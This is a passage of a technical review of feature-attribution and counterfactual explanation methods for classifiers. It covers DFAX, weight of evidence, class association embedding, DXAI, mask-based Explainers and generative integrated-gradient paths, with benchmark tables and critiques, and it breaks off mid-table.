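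A surgeon deciding where to cut, or a scientist looking for signs of a disease, needs to know where the signal comes from. The weights could be large for healthy tissue that only helps to cancel noise, and small for the tissue that produces the signal. The pattern is a better guide, provided that the classifier has removed most of the noise, but it shows only association and can't establish that a region causes anything.

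Changing a suppressor could change a bank's prediction about a person refused a loan without making that person any more likely to repay. Knowing what the model uses is enough if the person only wants the loan, but to become a safer borrower, they need to know what causes people to default.

An auditor checking a hiring model for sex discrimination needs to know both whether the model uses a feature and what the feature does in the model. Suppose x₁ is a test score that depends partly on ability and partly on the applicant's sex, and x₂ records sex. The classifier x₁ − x₂ gives sex a large weight, which cancels the effect of sex on the test score and makes the output independent of sex. If an auditor saw that weight and had x₂ deleted, the classifier would use x₁ alone, and its output would depend on the applicant's sex.

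## DFAX: scoring features by how typical they are of a class

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, AAAI 2026) presents Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations (DFAX). The method needs only a dataset and the label that the classifier gives each row, whereas computing a pattern takes a model's weights, or at least its numerical outputs. A feature scores highly if the input's value for it is common among rows with the same predicted label as the input and rare among the rest.

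### Explanations that the data support

According to Li and Ting, an attribution score should measure how much a feature's value influenced the classifier towards its prediction, and the data distribution should support the score. The second condition means a method has to build its explanation from an unmodified dataset drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It may not create new inputs, because the classifier's behaviour on inputs it will never receive is irrelevant to how it works in use.

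LIME breaks this rule because it fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. An altered patient record might describe a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms. The usual, sampled version of SHAP also breaks it because it fills in unknown features with values from other rows, which can produce equally impossible patients.

One version of SHAP passes. It retrains the classifier on every subset of the features and compares the retrained versions' predictions. With 16 features, that means training about 65,000 classifiers, and only the one with all the features is the classifier the user asked about. DLIME, a variant of LIME that fits a linear model to a cluster of real rows, also passes, though Li and Ting object that it ignores the rest of the dataset.

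A good argument for the rule is that models fitted to the same data can be equally accurate and still disagree where there were no data, as Freiesleben and König point out in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023). They consider explanations that rely on the models' behavior there hard to interpret, but accept them for debugging and robustness checks.

Users of SHAP have the same disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who recommend treating the features as independent for almost all uses, and Aas and colleagues, who object that this evaluates the model on implausible inputs. The version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features could in principle satisfy the rule, but it requires estimating the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this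 as non-trivial. DFAX avoids this estimation by scoring each feature separately.

### From values to densities

The DFAX score of feature i is

φᵢ = p(xᵢ | predicted class) − p(xᵢ | all other classes)

Here p is a probability density, which is high where values lie close together and low where they are sparse. DFAX groups the rows by the classifier's predictions, not by their true labels.

A dataset contains a limited number of values, so DFAX has to estimate the densities. Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump over each value and averages the humps. Where many values are close together, the humps overlap and the estimate is high. The user chooses the width of the humps, called the bandwidth. Narrow humps give a spiky estimate that reflects random variation in the sample, and wide ones blur real differences. Li and Ting use Gaussian humps by default.

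Suppose x₁ follows a bell curve with variance 1 in both groups, with a mean of 1 among inputs predicted as A and −1 among those predicted as B. For an input predicted as A with x₁ = 1, the density is 0.399 in group A and 0.054 in group B, so the score is 0.345. If x₁ were −1, the score would be −0.345, because that value is more typical of B. A feature with the same distribution in both groups scores 0 at every value, so a suppressor variable such as the heartbeat sensor scores 0 when the predictions are correct.

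### A difference or a ratio?

Li and Ting describe DFAX as the first attribution method to work directly from the data distribution. That is hard to accept, because Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had already proposed a close relative. They use the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure:

log [p(xᵢ | class) / p(xᵢ | alternative)]

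If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also estimate the probabilities from the classifier's predictions. When there are too many features to model together, they treat each one separately, and the result is DFAX with a log ratio in place of a difference. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) lists a few later uses, including some for visual concepts in images.

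The choice between a difference and a ratio matters. The table continues the bell-curve example for inputs predicted as A. Its middle column shows the scores DFAX would give if it had plenty of data and the humps had a standard deviation of 1.

| Value of x₁ | DFAX, exact densities | DFAX, bandwidth of 1 | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.178 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.190 | 4 |
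| 3 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 6 |

A value of 3 is about 400 times as common in A as in B, while a value of 1 is about 7 times as common. A doctor would normally treat the more extreme reading as the stronger clue, but with exact densities, DFAX scores a value of 3 less than a sixth as high as a value of 1, because 3 is rare in both groups.

When a value rarely occurs in the other classes, the difference stays stable, while the log ratio becomes very large and depends on a handful of rows. But if the features are independent within each class, the log ratios, or weights of evidence, add up to the change in the log odds of the class. DFAX lacks completeness, and Li and Ting leave the study of its formal properties to future work.

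### Results on ten datasets

Li and Ting tested DFAX on tabular, text and image datasets with 520 to 70,000 rows and 7 to 784 features. They compared it with SHAP and with four methods that fit a simple model near the input: DLIME, LINEX, SLISE and MAPLE. They also included a random ordering of the features as a check.

The deletion and insertion tests used 100 held-out inputs per dataset and replaced features with random numbers. Each test was repeated 100 times. Each table cell gives the deletion score first (lower is better), then the insertion score (higher is better). HER2st contains measurements of gene activity in breast tumours, and FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

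| Dataset | Classifier (accuracy) | DFAX | DLIME | SHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Random forest (98%) | 0.54 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| HER2st | Random forest (73%) | 0.12 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Rice | Logistic regression (91%) | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Waveform | Logistic regression (86%) | 0.26 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
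| Bankruptcy | AdaBoost (97%) | 0.59 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | Naive Bayes (76%) | 0.12 / 0.99 | 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Pen-written digits | Support vector machine (99%) | 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| Dry beans | Support vector machine (98%) | 0.31 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.50 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network (99%) | 0.16 / 0.93 | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
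| FMNIST | Neural network (94%) | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Average | | 0.32 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.58 |

DFAX won by a wide margin on the tumour data and the MNIST digits, won by a small margin on the bankruptcy data, and roughly tied with DLIME on the diabetes data. In another test on the tumour data, Li and Ting kept the 157 highest-scoring of each cell's 314 genes and randomised the rest. The classifier's label stayed the same for 95.64% of cells when DFAX scored the genes, and for 79.51% when DLIME did. DFAX was also the fastest method on all three datasets they timed, often by orders of magnitude. It needs no new predictions for each explanation, and with suitable humps it can summarise the dataset in advance.

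These effects are large, but the comparison probably overstates DFAX's advantage. SHAP did about as badly as a random ordering on the rice data, where the classifier was a logistic regression with seven features. For such a model, a feature's SHAP score for the log odds equals the average fall in the log odds when a random value replaces that feature, so few orderings should do better on this test. SHAP's poor result is more likely due to something in the set-up, such as the treatment of negative scores or the choice of output, than to a weakness in the method.

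DLIME and SLISE were at a disadvantage for a different reason, which is that they score a feature by its coefficient, a slope. A positive slope means that higher values favour the class, but a below-average value counts against it, so removing the feature tends to raise the class's probability. DFAX scores depend on the input's value, as the test requires. Multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value would have made the comparison fairer.

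The naive Bayes classifier also suits DFAX unusually well, because it predicts by combining the class-conditional probabilities of individual features. The tests also replace values at random, which creates the kind of inputs that the definition rules out. Li and Ting reply that their rule applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating one.

Li and Ting chose the settings for DFAX and most of its rivals by their deletion and insertion scores on separate inputs. They had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, but for the movie reviews and FMNIST, the best humps had a standard deviation of about 22. Humps that wide are almost flat over ordinary data. The difference in densities then mostly reflects how much closer the value is, in average squared distance, to the rows of the predicted class than to the others. In the bell-curve example, the score becomes proportional to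 x₁, so a value of 3 counts three times as much as a value of 1, as with the weight of evidence. On the diabetes data, the best humps were so narrow (about 0.007) that only near-exact matches counted. DFAX's good results on different datasets therefore come from almost different methods.

### When features matter only together

In an exclusive-or task, a classifier predicts A when two features differ and B when they match. Suppose the features, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. Each feature is then 1 in half of the inputs labelled A and in half of those labelled B. With these shares in place of densities, DFAX gives both features ½ − ½ = 0 for every input, although together they determine the label. At the input (1, 0), SHAP gives each feature ¼. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected probability of A at ½, while knowing both raises it to 1, and SHAP splits that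 increase equally between them.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, tried this task with 10,000 samples. Every measure that scored one feature at a time, including the accuracy gained by training XGBoost on a single feature, gave both features 0. SHAP gave the two features equal, positive importance.

Real data are rarely so perfectly balanced, and even a slight imbalance can make the explanation worse. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability 0.6. At (1, 0), DFAX scores x₁ at −0.19 and x₂ at 0.19. It now treats x₁ as evidence against A, even though flipping either feature would change the label to B. SHAP scores x₁ at 0.16 and x₂ at 0.36.

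Li and Ting plan to extend DFAX to groups of features. Scoring the pair together would solve the original problem, because (1, 0) makes up half of A's inputs and none of B's. But pairs fail too when the label depends on whether three such features contain an odd number of ones. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows that the expected output then stays at ½ until all three features are known, so every pair would score 0. The number of possible groups also doubles with each extra feature, and estimating a density takes much more data as the group grows.

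*On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) suggests that true exclusive-or effects are uncommon in real datasets, partly because feature selection methods work well in practice while ignoring them. This is plausible for tables, because people usually choose columns that each have some bearing on the outcome. It is less convincing for photographs in which dogs and cats can appear anywhere. Each pixel then has nearly the same distribution in both classes, so DFAX has the same difficulty as PatternLocal. MNIST and FMNIST avoid this because their objects are centred.

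A milder form of the problem is probably common. DFAX gives a feature value the same score in every input with the same predicted label, whatever the other features are. In credit scoring, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds that the age of a credit file can count for or against an applicant depending on the rest of the record. It measures what a feature adds once other features are known.

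### The same predictions, the same explanation

Suppose a hospital measures every patient's temperature with two thermometers, and the readings in its dataset always agree. One classifier uses only the first thermometer, while another applies the same rule to the second. Both give every row the same label, so DFAX gives them identical explanations, with equal credit for each thermometer. If the first thermometer breaks, only the first classifier will go wrong, but the scores don't show which classifier that is.

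A gradient would distinguish the two classifiers, and so would sampled SHAP, because it evaluates inputs on which the thermometers disagree. The data contain no such inputs, so the rule against made-up inputs forbids evaluating them. Two models that assign the same label to every row in the dataset must therefore get the same DFAX scores, though their SHAP scores can be quite different. Any other method that uses only the labels a model assigns to real rows will also fail to distinguish them.

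The example also shows a conflict within Li and Ting's definition. The definition requires an attribution to measure the influence of a feature's value on the classifier, but the second thermometer has no influence on the first classifier. On a plain reading, DFAX satisfies the condition about data but not the condition about influence.

Li and Ting consider it an advantage that DFAX is "fully decoupled from the classifier", because this helps when querying a classifier takes a lot of resources or its owner won't allow access. They add that a user can replace the predictions with true labels, and DFAX will then explain the class structure of the data without any classifier. They think most users want to know how a model behaves on the kind of data it was trained for, and that studying its behaviour across the whole input space has few practical uses.

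True labels can easily replace the predictions in DFAX, which suggests that the explanation retains little of the classifier. If 99% of the predictions on the dataset are correct, the two versions will usually give almost the same scores. They can differ more when the classifier makes more mistakes. In the bell-curve example, suppose the two curves describe the true classes, with equally many inputs in each, and a classifier predicts A whenever x₁ is positive. At x₁ = 1, the score is 0.345 with true labels but 0.453 with predictions, because none of the inputs predicted as B has a positive x₁. DFAX therefore describes the classifier only through how it sorts the dataset's rows into classes, and ignores where it draws the boundaries between those classes.

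Whether that is enough depends on what the scores are used for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this with two versions of SHAP. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features could still give body mass index some credit, because the index is correlated with features the model did use. DFAX would do the same if the index differed between the predicted classes.

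Chen and colleagues then explained a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the version that treats features as independent, so that version was more useful to applicants who wanted a loan. But in a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the version that respects correlations found more of the right genes, because it spread credit to related genes that the model had left out. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most applications. Li and Ting cite them for the distinction but take the opposite view.

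Freiesleben and König, whom Li and Ting also cite in support, warn against confusing the actual reasons for a decision with good reasons for it. They mention "explainers" that use nothing from a model except the single prediction. DFAX uses considerably more, one prediction per row, but the warning applies to some of the evidence for it. For a review that compares a film to "a bad sitcom", DFAX picked out "bad" and DLIME picked out "humor". A person would choose "bad" too, but that doesn't show that the classifier relied on it. The deletion and insertion tests are better evidence, despite their faults, because they measure the classifier's response. They suggest that features typical of a class are often the ones a classifier uses.

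Access to the model doesn't guarantee an informative explanation either. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some models that are consistent with the prediction. It proves that, without assuming the model is simple in some way, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees. DFAX scores can reveal something about how a classifier labels a dataset, but they add nothing for a user who already has the data and those labels.

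Comparing DFAX scores computed from predictions with those computed from true labels could still help to find a classifier's mistakes. Fryer and colleagues did something similar with a different measure of dependence. They fitted a linear model to data in which three features had an effect only in combination, then measured how strongly the true outcomes and the model's predictions depended on each feature. The predictions depended too much on one of the three features and too little on the other two. DFAX might expose the same kind of error if the classifier is wrong often enough for the two sets of scores to differ.

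## Class association embedding and other learned models of class features

DFAX scores each pixel separately, so it works poorly when the relevant feature can appear anywhere in an image. A second neural network, trained on many images of each class, can learn to find and redraw that feature wherever it is. Given a chest X-ray with signs of pneumonia, such a network might draw the same chest without them, and the differences between the two images then serve as the explanation.

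The new picture is a counterfactual image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as any image that changes the classification, and considers it better the closer it is to the original. By that definition alone, invisible changes that move a photograph across the nearest decision boundary would count as very good explanations. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) adds that the image should look realistic and that the changes should make sense to a person. Most methods therefore use a generative network, which has learned to produce realistic images.

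### Two codes for every image

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding*, introduced class association embedding (CAE). Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, then tested it on five datasets. An encoder turns an image x into two lists of numbers, a class code c and an individual code s. A decoder G turns the two codes back into an image:

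G(c, s) ≈ x

In the task of classifying faces by gender, the class code should hold features such as moustaches and lipstick. The individual code should hold everything else, including the outline of the face, the background and any glasses.

The sizes of the codes don't guarantee this separation. The class code has only 8 numbers, which keeps most irrelevant detail out of it. But the individual code has 256 × 64 × 64 numbers, about a million, which is five times as many as a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains. It could store the whole picture, moustache included. Training has to push the class features out, and it does so by swapping codes:

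1. Encode an image from class A as (c_A, s_A) and an image from class B as (c_B, s_B).
2. Swap the class codes and decode. G(c_B, s_A) should belong to class B but keep the individual character of the first image, and G(c_A, s_B) should do the reverse.
3. Encode these two new images, swap the class codes back and decode again. The results should match the originals.

Training reduces a weighted sum of errors. The largest weights go to differences between the original image and its reconstruction, both without a swap and after two swaps. Smaller weights go to changes in either code when the encoder processes a generated image, to generated images of the wrong class, and to images that a discriminator (a network trained to tell real images from generated ones) classifies as generated.

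The discriminator is mainly responsible for removing class features from the individual code. Suppose a moustache stays in the individual code and the swapped class code adds lipstick. The decoded face has both, which is rare in the data, so the discriminator will probably recognize the face as generated. Over many random pairs, the networks therefore do better by moving the moustache into the class code. This argument doesn't apply to a leftover feature that looks natural in either class, because the feature doesn't help the discriminator identify generated faces.

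### From a path to a map

To explain a prediction, Xie and colleagues encode the image and draw a straight line from its class code to the class code of an image from another class. They decode points along this line, always with the original individual code, which gives a series of images that gradually change class. They can stop when the classifier's label flips. The attribution map adds up the differences Δx between neighbouring images, weighting each by the change Δp in the classifier's probability over that step:

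map = Σₜ Δpₜ × Δxₜ

In a simpler version, they use the other image's class code unchanged and compare the resulting picture with the original.

Xie and colleagues argue that these paths avoid "local traps". Gradients and small alterations follow the direction in which the class probability falls fastest near the input, which may never lead to another class. A line between two class codes does lead to one, because the codes summarise the whole dataset.

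CAE therefore uses class associations to find a path between class regions. The class code describes features associated with each class, and the path ends where the label changes. But the path runs through an 8-dimensional space, and the method doesn't describe the boundary between the original high-dimensional regions. To check that the regions in the smaller space have no gaps, Xie and colleagues mixed existing class codes to make 2,000 new ones for each of four types of retinal scan. The classifier gave the intended label to between 93% and 98% of the images decoded from them.

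### Results from 2024

The five datasets were one of retinal scans, two of brain scans, one of chest X-rays and one of faces. Each had 2,400 to 47,009 training images. Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet50 classifier on each dataset and compared CAE with nine other methods. They covered the highest-scoring pixels with small patches of random values and measured the average fall in the probability of the correct class, where a larger fall is better. The table leaves out four methods, none of which came first or second on any dataset. StylEx, LAGAN and ICAM-reg also generate counterfactual images.

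| Dataset | LIME | Grad-CAM | StylEx | LAGAN | ICAM-reg | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.513 | 0.365 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.571 |
| Brain scans, first set | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.116 |
| Brain scans, second set | 0.387 | 0.267 | 0.584 | 0.578 | 0.510 | 0.605 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.695 | 0.485 | 0.818 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.917 |
| Faces | 0.261 | 0.101 | 0.089 | 0.274 | 0.222 | 0.293 |

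CAE came first every time, but except on the retinal scans, its lead over the second-best method was at most 0.021. Xie and colleagues call the improvement significant without giving a margin of error for these scores. After 3 to 19 hours of training, CAE took 25 milliseconds per map, compared with 19 seconds for LIME and almost four minutes for StylEx.

CAE's clearest advantage was in its class codes. When Xie and colleagues swapped these codes between test images, the classifier gave the new images the intended label in 89% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The range was 16% to 82% for ICAM-reg, the most similar competing design. A simple classifier given only CAE's 8-number class codes was 91% to 97% accurate.

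One of their examples raises doubts about what they count as a correct explanation. On a retinal scan, LIME highlighted both the lesion and a patch outside the tissue. Covering the patch lowered the classifier's probability, though not enough to change the label. Xie and colleagues call the patch a false positive and an example of a local trap. It is irrelevant to the disease, but the classifier did respond to it. The response may be an artefact of covering part of the image, or the classifier may have learned something it shouldn't have, which an auditor would want to know.

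### Later work on medical data

*A Weakly Supervised and Globally Explainable Learning Framework for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024) uses CAE to locate tumours. It combines the individual code of a scan with a tumour and the class code of a normal scan to generate a tumour-free version of the same brain. The difference between the original scan and the generated one marks the tumour. This is a sensible use of the method, but the result describes the patient's brain rather than a classifier.

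*Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* (2026) introduces class-association manifold learning, a successor to CAE from the same group. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), the method compresses a model's decisions into 8 dimensions with a loss of only about 1% to 3% in accuracy. The researchers tested it on heart recordings, gene activity and several kinds of medical image. Experts who didn't know which method had produced each explanation preferred the new method's by a large margin.

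The small loss shows that 8 numbers can hold enough information to reproduce most of the labels, but a classifier could produce the same labels using different features. The experts' preference is also hard to interpret. If a classifier relies on a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, a correct explanation should highlight the stamp, and doctors would probably dislike that explanation.

### Splitting the picture, or masking it

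Kadar and Gilboa (2024), in *DXAI*, divide the image itself into two pictures that add up to the original:

x = ψ_agnostic + ψ_distinct

The class-agnostic part is the closest image to x for which the classifier gives every class the same probability. The class-distinct part is x minus the agnostic part. With two classes, the agnostic part is the nearest boundary point, so this definition relies on class regions as much as BIG does. In the earlier linear example with the score 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, the input (2, 1) splits into an agnostic part of (0.4, 0.2) and a distinct part of (1.6, 0.8) under Euclidean distance. With more than two classes, all of them must have equal probability at the agnostic part.

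When Kadar and Gilboa searched for the agnostic image directly, the distinct part resembled noise, much like the tiny changes that cross the nearest decision boundary. They therefore train several image generators whose outputs add up to the picture, with the first intended to produce the distinct part. During training, they mix the other generators' outputs for the correct class and a random second class in random proportions. The mixture must still resemble the original and get the intended label from the classifier. This works best if those generators produce the same output for both classes and only the first generator's output differs. Removing the distinct part makes the class probabilities only approximately equal.

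Unlike a heat map, a picture can show colour and texture. If peppers differ mainly in colour, for example, a heat map can mark the pepper but can't show that its redness matters. DXAI works best when one class has something that the others lack, such as a beard, a tumour or parked cars in an aerial photograph.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, hide parts of the picture instead of redrawing them. They train a second network, the Explainer, to output a mask for every class in a single pass, with a value from 0 (hide) to 1 (show) for each pixel. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the Explainer learns to produce masks that let the classifier recognise the right classes from what is shown and leave it as uncertain as possible about what is hidden. Two further penalties keep the masks small and smooth.

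The Explainer's masks were clearly specific to their classes. For photographs containing a dog, a VGG-16 classifier with 20 classes gave "dog" an average probability of 58.0%. With the Explainer's dog mask the probability was 57.6%, and with its cat mask it fell to 5.9%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. With Grad-CAM, the dog mask gave 41.9% and the cat mask 8.2%. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same kind of network with an older method's objective, the resulting cat mask left the probability of "dog" at 57.6%, so class specificity depended strongly on the objective.

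In a photograph of a train, the Explainer's mask included the tracks. Other methods highlighted them too, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate tracks with trains. In a photograph of a horse, the mask also included some bars below the animal, but four other methods put most of the importance on the horse. Stalder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the classifier used the bars or the Explainer was wrong.

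The Explainer also uses true labels to decide which masks should reveal evidence. Stalder and colleagues prefer true labels to the classifier's predictions because they help the Explainer handle objects that the classifier misses. But a mask that shows a boat the classifier missed doesn't explain why the classifier missed it. Stalder and colleagues assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training images, which makes the choice between true and predicted labels less important.

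### Do generated paths improve attributions?

Generative networks can also supply a path for integrated gradients. The usual straight line from a black image passes through darkened copies of the photograph, where the classifier's gradients may be unreliable. Several recent methods run a generative model backwards from the photograph to an image of random noise and collect gradients along the curved path between the two. They gave better results than integrated gradients with a black baseline. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) points out that these methods change both the baseline and the path, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

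To separate the two, they write any path from a baseline x′ to an input x as a straight line plus a deviation ξₜ, which is zero at both ends:

γ(t) = (1 − t)x′ + tx + ξₜ

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so changing the path can only shift attribution from one feature to another, and only if the features interact. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), every path gives each feature a score of 1 for f = x₁ + x₂. For f = x₁x₂, the straight line gives each feature ½, while a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1.

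Some methods are based on optimal transport, which pairs noise images with photographs so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Kavak and Wachinger also use a known property of optimal transport to prove that if the pairing is exactly optimal and both distributions are suitably smooth, every path is a straight line. The method is then just integrated gradients with a specially chosen noise image as the baseline. Trained networks only approximate the optimum, so their paths can still curve, and experiments are needed to tell whether the curves help.

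The experiments used 3,500 photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, with two classifiers for each of the three datasets. The paths came from two generative models. PixelDiT's paths are fairly straight, while those from an OpenAI diffusion model curve more. Nine measures covered faithfulness, localisation and whether the map changes when the target class does. Each table cell shows how many of 48 tests favoured the first option, how many showed no clear difference, and how many favoured the second.

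| Comparison | PixelDiT | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path, with the same two ends | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Another photograph's baseline or the photograph's own, both with straight lines | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Plain random noise and a straight line, or the full generative method | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

In the first row, straightening the path clearly helped with the diffusion model. With PixelDiT, the generated path won slightly more often than the straight line, although 6 of its 13 wins came from one measure. These results support the claim that curved paths bring no consistent benefit, but not the claim that straight lines are always at least as good. The second row is evidence against choosing a special noise image for each photograph, since shuffling the noise images did no harm and often helped. In the third row, plain noise,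 which needs no generative model, did at least as well in most tests.

Averaging integrated gradients over 16 random noise baselines gave the best results. Its average deletion score was 0.090, compared with 0.136 for PixelDiT, and its average insertion score was 0.458, compared with 0.335. It needed 16 times as many gradient steps as a single path. Averaging 16 different paths from one noise baseline took the same number of steps but did worse in 40 of 48 tests, so the extra computation doesn't fully explain the improvement.

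The tests may exaggerate the advantage of noise over a black baseline, because they replaced deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is usually close to that average. This shouldn't affect the comparisons in the table much, since the generative methods also start from noise.

Kavak and Wachinger also criticise DiffIG, which steers its paths with a network trained to predict a score based on insertion and deletion. In DiffIG's own tests, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score without the steering.

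These findings don't refute CAE, which uses its generative network to produce an image from another class, not merely a path from noise. Kavak and Wachinger accept that generative models may be valuable for counterfactual images, and they didn't test paths through compressed codes. Their approach suggests a useful control for CAE, in which a plain blend of the first and last images replaces its series of decoded images. In CAE's simpler version, the path can't matter because the map depends only on the two end images.

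### The classifier or the data?

In the earlier hospital example, two thermometers always agree and the classifier uses only the first. A network trained on the hospital's records would learn to change both readings together, so CAE would give them the same attribution. Weighting each step by the change in the classifier's probability doesn't fix this, because the weight applies to everything that changed in that step. Integrated gradients along the same path would assign the second reading zero, because the classifier's gradient with respect to it is zero.

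In CAE, the classifier may have even less influence. Xie and colleagues train the discriminator on labelled images, and using the target classifier for this is optional. If someone trains CAE on true labels without the classifier and then uses the simpler version of the map, the explanation does not depend on the classifier. DXAI and the Explainer train against the classifier, so their results can reflect what it has learned.

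Researchers disagree about whether independence from the classifier is a fault. He and Gori deliberately exclude the classifier. They train a network to separate what two sets of medical images share from what is specific to each, then swap only the specific part. They argue that guidance from a classifier can lead to edits that follow its shortcuts instead of real differences between the classes. That is a good reason to exclude the classifier when studying a disease, but those shortcuts are among the most important things to find when checking a classifier. Verjans and Liao (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object instead that methods with separate encoders and generators neglect the features and boundaries that the classifier has learned. Their method works in the classifier's own feature space and reflects the image's features across each boundary as if it were a mirror.

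The high success rate of CAE's swaps shows that the classifier responds to the whole change, but not which parts of the change it responds to. A more informative check would copy one highlighted area at a time from the counterfactual image into the original and record the classifier's output. In the example of the two thermometers, changing only the second reading would have no effect, which would show that it was wrongly credited. Some areas may matter only in combination, so the check should also copy several at once. However, partial copies can look unnatural, and the classifier may react to that.

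Another check is to change the classifier and keep the data the same, as Shih and colleagues did when they scrambled a classifier's weights. A more realistic test would explain the same photographs for two working classifiers, one that relies on a watermark and one that ignores it. The network that learns the class features would have to see the same images in both cases. If the maps highlight the watermark equally for both classifiers, they describe the photographs rather than what each classifier uses.

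Researchers should also test whether the codes are separate. He and Gori predicted the class of brain scans from each of their two codes. Predictions from the code for tumour features were 95% accurate and those from the code for common features were 58% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, so the split was good but not perfect. Any class information left in the common code stays in the picture after a swap, so the map can miss it.

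Building counterfactuals from real images avoids some of the problems of a generative network. In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) warn that generated images can merge features of different classes. Their method uses the classifier at every step, replacing parts of its internal representation of one image with parts from a real image of another class until the prediction changes. But to make the results clearer, they allow changes only within the main object, so the method couldn't reveal that a classifier recognises trains by their tracks.

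An easier check uses misclassified images, where the classifier's label differs from the true one. Suppose a classifier labels a healthy scan as diseased. A network trained on true labels should find no lesion to remove, so its map should be nearly blank. If the network has instead learned the classifier's behaviour, it should remove whatever caused the false alarm, and the classifier should then label the scan healthy.

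## Tracing a class's weights back to the image

CAE learns from a collection of images what distinguishes the classes, so its maps may describe the data more than the classifier. The classifier's own description of each class is in the weights of its last layer. Many image networks end with a stack of feature maps, or channels, like those that Grad-CAM uses. The network averages each channel over all positions (global average pooling), and each class score is a weighted sum of these averages. A channel counts as evidence for a class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative.

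Reading class evidence from these weights involves no class regions, but it often comes with the assumption that deep layers discard the background and the classifier picks from what remains. Maps from Grad-CAM and similar methods suggest this because they tend to show a bright patch on the object and little elsewhere. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, calls this the Spatial Funnel Hypothesis and argues that it is false, but concedes that no individual paper explicitly commits to it.

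### Class scores at every position

A simple way to see what reaches the last layer is to apply its weights before the averaging step, as Karjauv does in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026). If Aᵏ(u) is the value of channel k at position u, the local score of class j is

zⱼ(u) = Σₖ wⱼₖ Aᵏ(u) + bⱼ

Because the last layer is linear, the ordinary class score is exactly the average of the local scores. In a typical network, these form a 7 by 7 grid, with a score for every class in each cell. For a single class, the grid is almost the same as the Grad-CAM map of the last layer. The gradient of the class score with respect to channel k is proportional to wⱼₖ at every position, so Grad-CAM weights the channels in the same proportions. However, it leaves out the constant bⱼ and discards negative values.

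Averaging can hide strong local evidence. Suppose a grid has four cells, with local scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 for "spider" and 1, 3, 3 and 3 for "spider web". The averages are 2 and 2.5, so the network labels the picture "spider web" even though the highest score in the grid is for "spider".

Karjauv tested five networks on ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. In about 94% of photographs, the correct class had the highest score in at least one cell that overlapped a box. The table shows how often the correct class scored highest in individual object cells, and how often it also scored highest in at least one background cell. For the last column, Karjauv covered the object before running the network. All values are percentages.

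| Network | Accuracy on whole images | Object cells with correct class | Images with correct class in background | Same, object covered |
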